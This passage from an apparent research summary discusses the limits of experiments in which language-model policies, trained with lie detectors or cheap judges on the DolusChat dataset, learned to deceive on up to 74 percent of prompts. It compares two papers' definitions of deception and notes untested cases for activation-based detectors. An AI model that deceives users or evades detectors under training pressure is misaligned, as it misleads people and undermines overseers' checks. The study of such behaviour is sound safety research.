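The judges in these experiments are formulas. Every comparison sets a truthful answer against a deceptive one, whereas most pairs in real preference data differ in other ways. The rewards also don't depend on how useful an answer is. A real cheap judge might prefer a helpful honest answer to a clumsy lie, so the gain of 1 is an assumption rather than an estimate from real judges.

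The rates of deception also depend on what counts as deceptive. Cundy and Gleave counted answers that contradicted the prompt, while Hollinsworth and colleagues also counted misleading omissions. The eight-billion-parameter policy that deceived on 74 percent of prompts by the broader standard did so on 57.5 percent by the narrower one. A person checked the 33 answers on which the two standards disagreed and sided with the broader one on 28. In a separate check of 50 answers from the dataset, GPT-4o's judgments matched a person's 86 percent of the time.

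All the policies learned from DolusChat, where anyone who reads the prompt can spot the lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues point out that a language model could also spot it by reading the text, and would outperform a detector based on internal activity. Detectors based on internal activity would be most useful when the evidence of a lie is not in the text, but neither paper tests this case. The experiments also leave out models that reason at length before answering, and training on problems with checkable solutions, which makes up a growing share of model training.
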